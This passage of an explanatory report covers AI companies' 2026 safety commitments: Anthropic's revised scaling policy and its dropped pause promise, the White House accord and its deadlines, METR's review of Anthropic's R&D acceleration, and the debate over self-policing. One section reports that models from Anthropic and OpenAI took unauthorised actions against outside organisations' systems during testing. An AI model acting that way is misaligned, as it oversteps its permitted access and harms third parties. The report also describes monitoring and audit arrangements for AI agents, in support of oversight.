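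The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Outside reviewers see a report with almost nothing removed and publish their views on its reasoning and on the redactions in the public version. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In February, none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to meet the first condition.

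### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version of the policy, has been in force since 8 July. Some of the revisions since February strengthen oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to disclose every redaction. Another revision narrows access to complete reports. In February Anthropic promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but the requirement now covers only 200 employees. The rest see a version with minimal redactions.

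After readers questioned its decision to drop the promise to pause, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. This is more a reassurance than a binding commitment, because Anthropic could consider pausing and decide against it.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for AI research twice. A company now reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

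On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. He points out that both statements can be true, because the first is a forecast about the company and the second is about one model. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the first statement.

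Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic's own plans commit it to logging all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and submit its reports on all this to outside review. The industry recommendations for the same threshold include security at roughly RAND's level 4, which Anthropic does not promise to reach alone.

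Later that month Anthropic went beyond the policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He has a point, since two weeks is little time to discover what a new model might do, but Anthropic did slow down without a promise requiring it to.

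### Why Anthropic said it could not keep the promise

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that the old policy had partly worked, pushing the company to build better filters and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use the test results to convince governments and competitors to act.

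That failed partly because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic could handle the uncertainty internally by applying safeguards as a precaution, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for making everyone else do the same.

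This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds can serve as a public alarm, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can also pause as a precaution when unsure.

Anthropic next argued that no company could achieve the strictest security alone. It quoted RAND's finding that level 5, meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic moved to the industry recommendations is level 4, and RAND's finding about level 5 does not show that level 4 is out of reach. Level 4 may still be too expensive for a company whose competitors do not pay for it, but that is an argument about competition rather than feasibility.

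Williams and Freund also note that if crossing a threshold leads to very expensive measures or a pause, a company has a reason to conclude that it has not crossed it. A promise meant to make a company cautious could therefore lead it to assess risks less honestly.

Most of the case for version 3.0 depends on a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone may achieve little and fall behind. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

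### When a lone pause makes the world safer

Whether Anthropic is right depends on how competitors respond, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Two developers, Careful and Careless, are each about to build a powerful model. Over the next year, Careful's model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and Careless's a 4% risk, for a total of about 5%. Careful considers pausing for a year, which would reduce its own share to zero.

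| What happens | Careful | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Careful pauses; Careless carries on as before | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Careful pauses; Careless gains its customers and has no safeguards to copy | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Careful pauses; Careless slows down because nobody is close behind | 0% | 3% | 3% |

A lone pause makes things worse only if it raises Careless's risk by more than the 1 percentage point it removes. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the pause making a careless competitor noticeably more dangerous, not just on such a competitor existing.

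The result also depends on how dangerous Careful's own model is. If its risk is 3% instead of 1%, the total without a pause is 7%. If Careless's risk again rises to 5.5%, the pause now lowers the total by 1.5 points. The argument against pausing alone is strongest when the careful company's model is fairly safe. Anthropic's old policy would not have required a pause in that case, because the company had promised to pause only when it could not make its own model acceptably safe.

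A pause might also persuade a government to act. In the worst row of the table, Careless's risk rises to 5.5%. If there is a 20% chance that Careful's pause alarms the government into requiring safeguards that cut Careless's risk to 1%, the average risk is 4.6% (80% of 5.5% plus 20% of 1%), which is better than the 5% without a pause. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of persuading the government is above about 11%.

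Anthropic's strongest reply is that a pause could raise the risk after the first year. Suppose the next generation of models carries a 10% risk if Careless builds it first and 6% if Careful does. If Careless otherwise carries on as before, a pause by Careful lowers the risk by 1 point now, but adds 4 points later if Careful is certain to lose the lead as a result. A company that expects AI to become much more dangerous therefore has good reason to protect its position. The pause is still worthwhile if the chance that it makes Careful lose the lead is below 25%, so a short pause by a company well ahead could reduce the total risk. Version 3.0 partly reflects this, because Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly in front.

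The evidence is mixed. Some competitors did adopt filters for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, which supports the idea that a careful leader makes others safer. But a company that stops training new models can keep studying its existing ones while its money lasts, so a pause need not end its safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops might slow its competitors. And in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, shelved a model over safety concerns, which a purely careless company would not have done. Anthropic showed that a lone pause could increase the total risk, but not that it usually would.

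### A lost alarm and lost trust

Williams and Freund worried mainly that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Keeping it would have shown that the company believed its own warnings enough to give up revenue. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high but defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

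The change also reduced trust in Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thought it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post under the same title, he described version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

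The footnote had made the promise conditional since 2023, as Anthropic's defenders can point out. But as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it. Anthropic's reputation benefited from this misunderstanding, so the company bears some responsibility for the later disappointment.

In the autumn, the critic Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's retreats, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These decisions are evidence of good conduct, but they do not replace a promise, because outsiders cannot use them to predict what the company will decide next.

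Other companies could also use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Meta and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in April. Google DeepMind's became mostly stricter. Meta softened its wording on halting, which fits this fear, but nobody has shown that it was following Anthropic.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they believed less had changed than the headlines suggested. In their account, the company had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They preferred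 the third option, and they valued the Risk Reports especially for covering models that the public cannot use.

They also criticized Anthropic for still setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They said it could have promised minimum staffing for the roadmap, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had.

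Their preference for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. But even an unreliable promise can do some good by making a bad decision more embarrassing, and Anthropic could have published Risk Reports without dropping the promise. It could also have kept the promise for cases where its own model is so dangerous that pausing alone would probably reduce the total risk. Overall, version 3.0 makes Anthropic more transparent but also makes it harder to hold the company to a pause.

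### Does the policy still satisfy paragraph IV?

In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. Version 3.4 has no such general rule. If neither of the two promises to delay applies, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve a model whose risk they consider high, as long as they explain why the benefits justify the risk. On a plain reading, this does not satisfy paragraph IV.

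The Seoul text requires thresholds that make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A general weighing of risks and benefits, which counts keeping Anthropic at the frontier as a benefit, is too loose to meet that requirement. This is so even though Anthropic could argue that its threshold for intolerable risk is now the point at which a model's risks outweigh its benefits, and that it would never knowingly cross it.

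Anthropic's better defence is the sentence that lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic published its reasons at length on the day the policy took effect. Some were scientific, such as the ambiguity of the thresholds. Others concerned politics and competition, and the Seoul text does not exclude such reasons. If the sentence applies even to paragraph IV, as its wording suggests, Anthropic still complies with the Seoul commitments as a whole. Its announcement does not mention the commitments, so the company has not made this argument.

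Anthropic's policy had already moved away from paragraph IV before 2026. Paragraph IV has no exception for when competitors are careless, but Anthropic broadened the one in its own policy five months after signing in Seoul. Version 3.0 departed from the paragraph much further and far more visibly.

None of this proves that Anthropic has released a model that paragraph IV would have forbidden. If its safeguards keep each model's risk tolerable, its conduct still matches what it promised in Seoul. But if they ever fall short while a careless competitor is close behind, its current policy allows it to continue.

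## June to December 2026: the White House accord and its deadlines

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump invited AI developers to let the federal government examine their most powerful models before release. Almost four months later, the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House on how they would check their own models. Companies could decline the invitation or the accord without penalty.

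### The June order and its unpublished framework

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached the threshold. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days.

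Those 30 days end when the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. This early access is partly meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer for the model. Trump had postponed signing a similar order in May, and the version he signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order does not authorise officials to require companies to obtain a licence or permit before release.

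The order is narrower than the Seoul commitments because its threshold concerns only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking. But the government itself sets this threshold, whereas ministers in Seoul only hoped to propose some. Because the tests are classified, a company can learn whether its model meets the threshold, but the public may not.

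On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the administration does not plan to publish it. Her sources and other press reports suggest that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.

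The framework appears to exclude models with openly released weights. That is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, because nobody can recall published weights. The framework would also reportedly limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review. If the report is accurate, the framework affects companies' internal use of new models, which the Seoul text did not clearly cover.

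### Models that reached outside systems

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In its own cybersecurity tests in July, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nolan reported. The institute attributed them to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

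The earlier commitments mostly concerned what a customer or thief might do with a model. In these cases nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders, and the harm occurred during testing, which is supposed to reveal dangers before they do damage. This is probably why the September accord includes a promise about models gaining access to systems.

### Who signed the accord

Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The accord takes its name from the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the White House listed SpaceX among the signatories in December.

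Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several attendees who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most important non-signatories, since both signed the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments and have published safety frameworks. All six companies that signed the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had made the 2023 pledges.

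Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). That may help explain why the accord is one page long and describes a structure for checking safety but doesn't set a safety standard.

### The four layers

Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits".

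| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Models in training and in use | Findings about abilities and behaviour; barriers to unintended access | Staff who run the controls, and the board committee | Which tests and protections; how much risk is too much |
| Internal team | Evidence of whether the controls work | Repairs and reports | The board committee | The team's size, independence and power to delay a release |
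| External auditor or evaluator | Whatever access the company gives | An independent assessment | The board committee | Who does it, by what method, and whether anyone publishes the result |
| Independent board committee | Reports from all three groups | Instructions to fix problems | No one else is named | What "independent" means; what happens if managers do not comply |

In the first layer, companies monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models (alignment meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Their controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Another incident like those of the summer would be hard to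 reconcile with the word "ensure", though a company could reply that it had promised controls and that any control can fail.

A recent case at Anthropic shows why the second layer is useful. It first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026 it did not run those filters on conversations with contractors, 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. The filters may have been excellent, but for eleven months nobody made sure they were switched on everywhere. A team whose only job was to check that controls were "operating as intended" would probably have found the gap much sooner.

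The third layer brings in outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it. The auditor also only has to determine whether the controls are working as intended. At Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, red-teamers got past the filter in 3 of 200 attempts. If Larkfield designed the filter to stop at least 95% of attacks, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended, because it stopped 98.5%. The auditor would not have to judge whether a 1.5% failure rate is tolerable in a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

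The board committee receives everyone's reports and must see that the company fixes any problems. This is better than leaving the matter to the people who run product launches, because directors who have read a bad audit cannot later plead ignorance. But a chief executive who controls most of the shareholders' votes can replace directors who object too often.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or report to the government, and there are no penalties. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but the accord gives them little means of doing so, since no signatory can see another's audit. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have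 already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

A signatory could still face legal consequences for lying. If it announced an audit it had never commissioned, a state could bring a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

### The deadlines set on 3 December

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company will:

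- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance (quoted in CNA, 2026).

As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet all five commitments before its auditor had tested any controls. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the board committee meets, so the committee may review compliance without a completed audit.

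Some of the work is also already done. Crowell & Moring observes that many developers have internal safety teams, and a committee of OpenAI's board already oversees its safety framework. The roadmap will be more informative because it is the only item that companies have to announce. Outsiders will be able to compare the six roadmaps and see which contain dates and measurable goals. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum that all six companies share or a separate minimum that each company sets for itself, and the word "internal" suggests the second.

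As of 6 December, none of these dates had passed. The task force's own report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February, 120 days after the task force was created. Task force members will have to write most of it before they know whether the companies met the January deadline.

### What is new since 2023 and 2024, and what has gone

The next table compares the accord with the two earlier sets of promises.

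| Subject | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies test | Not specified | Before deployment; in training "as appropriate" | During training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, bias and others | Severe risks, which each company selects | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to systems |
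| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Halting | None | No development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | None; companies must fix "issues" |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | Protect unreleased weights | Not mentioned |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | A published framework and an account of how the company follows it | None |
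| Information for governments | Share dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | Share withheld details "as appropriate" | None |
| Outsiders | Independent experts join red-teaming; rewards for reporting flaws | Explain their role, "if at all" | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | Not specified | Named roles and sufficient resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |
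| Marks on AI content, research on social risks, beneficial uses | Promised | Listed among current practices | Not mentioned |
| Deadlines | None | Framework by February 2025 | Five steps by January 2027, added in December |

The external auditor is the most valuable addition. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, a company could comply by announcing that no outsider had any role. The accord requires signatories to bring in an auditor, who examines whether their controls work, while most of the ratings described earlier could cover only what companies had written about their controls. The accord is also firmer on monitoring during training, since the Seoul text let companies skip early tests they considered inappropriate.

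The biggest loss is that the accord does not require a company to stop after a bad result. Suppose Larkfield's auditor finds the filter failing far more often than Larkfield intended. Under the Seoul commitments, Larkfield would have to hold the model back if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. Under the accord, it would have to repair the filter but could keep selling the model meanwhile.

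The accord also drops the earlier commitment to public reporting. When Google was late to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, critics could cite a promise the company had made, but the same delay would not conflict with anything in the accord. Outsiders will mostly have to rely on a company's own announcements to judge whether it is keeping its word.

The accord doesn't cancel the older promises. Crowell & Moring describe its four layers as additional to any other precautions, and the six companies remain Seoul signatories. A company that properly combined the accord with the Seoul commitments would set a threshold under the Seoul text, have the accord's auditor check the safeguards, and stop if they were too weak. The accord doesn't require this, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its general promise to pause.

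The two administrations also differ on whether voluntary commitments should become law. Biden's officials presented the 2023 pledges as a first step towards binding rules. The accord says only that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". States have moved faster on auditing, which is the vaguest part of the accord. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois now requires safety audits, and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. If that process works, it could give the accord's signatories a list of auditors that outsiders have reason to trust.

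### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The accord's auditors have not started work, but METR, the research non-profit that compared companies' safety frameworks, has done similar work. Its home page lists tests of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. Those tests are close to what the accord's third layer describes. METR also investigated the agents' behaviour in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

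METR's most extensive published review concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company that develops models faster has less time to discover what each one can do. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR needed mainly to analyse the data.

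METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was only 1.4. "About twice" is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

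METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate deserves less weight because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had previously found that people answer such questions poorly.

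Outsiders could not have reached this result. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who sees only released models can still argue that, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's public February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

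The August report covered models up to 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR could compare this with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible,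 but it would have left readers too confident that the speed-up was well below the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

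Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show competitors how to achieve it, worsening the risk that worried METR.

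His argument is sound for the details of Anthropic's methods but would be weaker for evidence that showed only how fast the company was moving. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of that kind, so they have to trust METR. That is easier because METR takes no fee and has publicly criticised Anthropic twice, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

The accord gives the public less than this. Its signatories will hire their own auditors, who will report to a committee of the board. Unless a company commits to more, an auditor that found a gap like the one between the two versions of Anthropic's August report would have no agreed way to tell anyone outside the company.

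After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a passage quoted by thezvi. Anthropic was more cautious in an amended filing for its share sale, telling investors that it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model as exceeding it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also warned that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. When Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, it was relying on forecasts, not its current models. METR's findings may have hastened that statement, or they may have made no difference, because McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis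 of where it stood.

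## Autumn 2026: the argument over whether self-policing is enough

On 29 September 2026, the day six company leaders signed the White House accord, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made developers give the government access to new models before release. President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" that afternoon. Both sides could by then cite three years of experience with voluntary promises. Older industries have policed themselves for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

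### The case for letting companies go first

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the accord because the companies were accepting responsibility for their products and adding new controls and audits, according to Sanger (2026) in the New York Times. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products. This position is most persuasive if a company loses more than anyone else from a disaster it causes. The maker of an unsafe model can lose customers, staff and much of its market value. OpenAI gave up a planned release in September although no law required it to.

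Trump added that the companies already face regulation by "the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". He has a point, since California is suing OpenAI under laws much older than its models. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, which would be too late for an engineered pandemic.

Opponents of legislation also fear writing bad rules. On 16 September Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress did not yet understand the technology well enough, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Europe's experience partly supports him, because its computing threshold may soon cover far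 more models than the drafters of its code had planned for. However, a legislature can put the basic duties in a statute and leave the technical standards to a body that updates them. Voluntary policies also go out of date, and the companies they are meant to restrain do the revising.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told Fox Business that if Congress were to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China" (AFP's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*). The strength of this argument depends on the rule. American companies could lose their lead under a long moratorium. The bill blocked on 29 September would have given officials 45 days with a model before release, about as long as the delay Anthropic imposed on its own next model in November. China already requires a security assessment, mostly of content, before a company offers generative AI to the public.

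Another argument is that voluntary promises can become law once companies have found out what works, a possibility the accord leaves open. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described the White House meeting as a way to start the process and find out which self-imposed rules the industry could work under (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

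California built its law on the companies' frameworks, so promises can lead to legislation. But Congress has still not passed a law of its own, more than three years after the companies made their 2023 pledges as an interim step toward federal rules.

### Who pays when a promise fails

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the first voluntary pledges in 2023, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised at the time that pledges "would not be enough". That was why Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan thinks the pace of AI since then has made the need for federal action clearer. He has consulted for Anthropic and other firms, but his role in the 2023 pledges makes it hard to dismiss him as an opponent of voluntary commitments.

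Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NEPM that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the competition that drives those decisions. His objection holds even if every executive is honest. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, can illustrate this.

Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1% chance this year of causing a disaster that costs society $1 trillion, including the loss of the whole company. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $2 billion.

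| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss avoided by the safeguard | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's shareholders | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

Larkfield loses everything in the disaster but still has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

This also limits what lawsuits can do. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants to make companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly. He says that "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). That should work well when an agent crashes a hospital system or forces a bank to close for a week, because a large developer could pay for the damage. In Larkfield's case, a court could take the whole company and recover only a tenth of the loss. Preventing harm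 on that scale would take rules that apply beforehand, or an outside insurer with a reason to price the risk carefully.

Investors do not reliably reward caution either. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after industry leaders called for slower development, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their value.

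Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, said on 3 December that Nvidia's Huang could not be trusted and that Congress had an obligation to pass laws (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). She was speaking after a hearing about national security concerns at the chipmaker, so her evidence has little to do with how companies test models. But her general point, that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, still applies to the accord, which Huang signed.

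The critics are right that there is no penalty for breaking the accord. A promise that puts a company at a disadvantage is also hard to keep alone, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. The critics' claim that voluntary promises achieve nothing is weaker, since thresholds in their own policies have led both Anthropic and OpenAI to accept restrictions.

### Companies that ask for rules and sign pledges

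AI companies have made some of the strongest calls for regulation. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on the day of Trump's June order. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the paper called for a binding national safety framework, compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make these safety decisions, but in September its president signed an accord that leaves them with the companies.

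Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the same accord less than three weeks after publishing an essay urging the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump replied by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the episode as a widening gap between Silicon Valley's urgency and Washington's reluctance.

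A company can ask for a rule and decline to follow it alone without contradicting itself, because its competitors could carry on as before. A voluntary pledge is a poor substitute for such a rule, but it places little burden on the companies that sign it.

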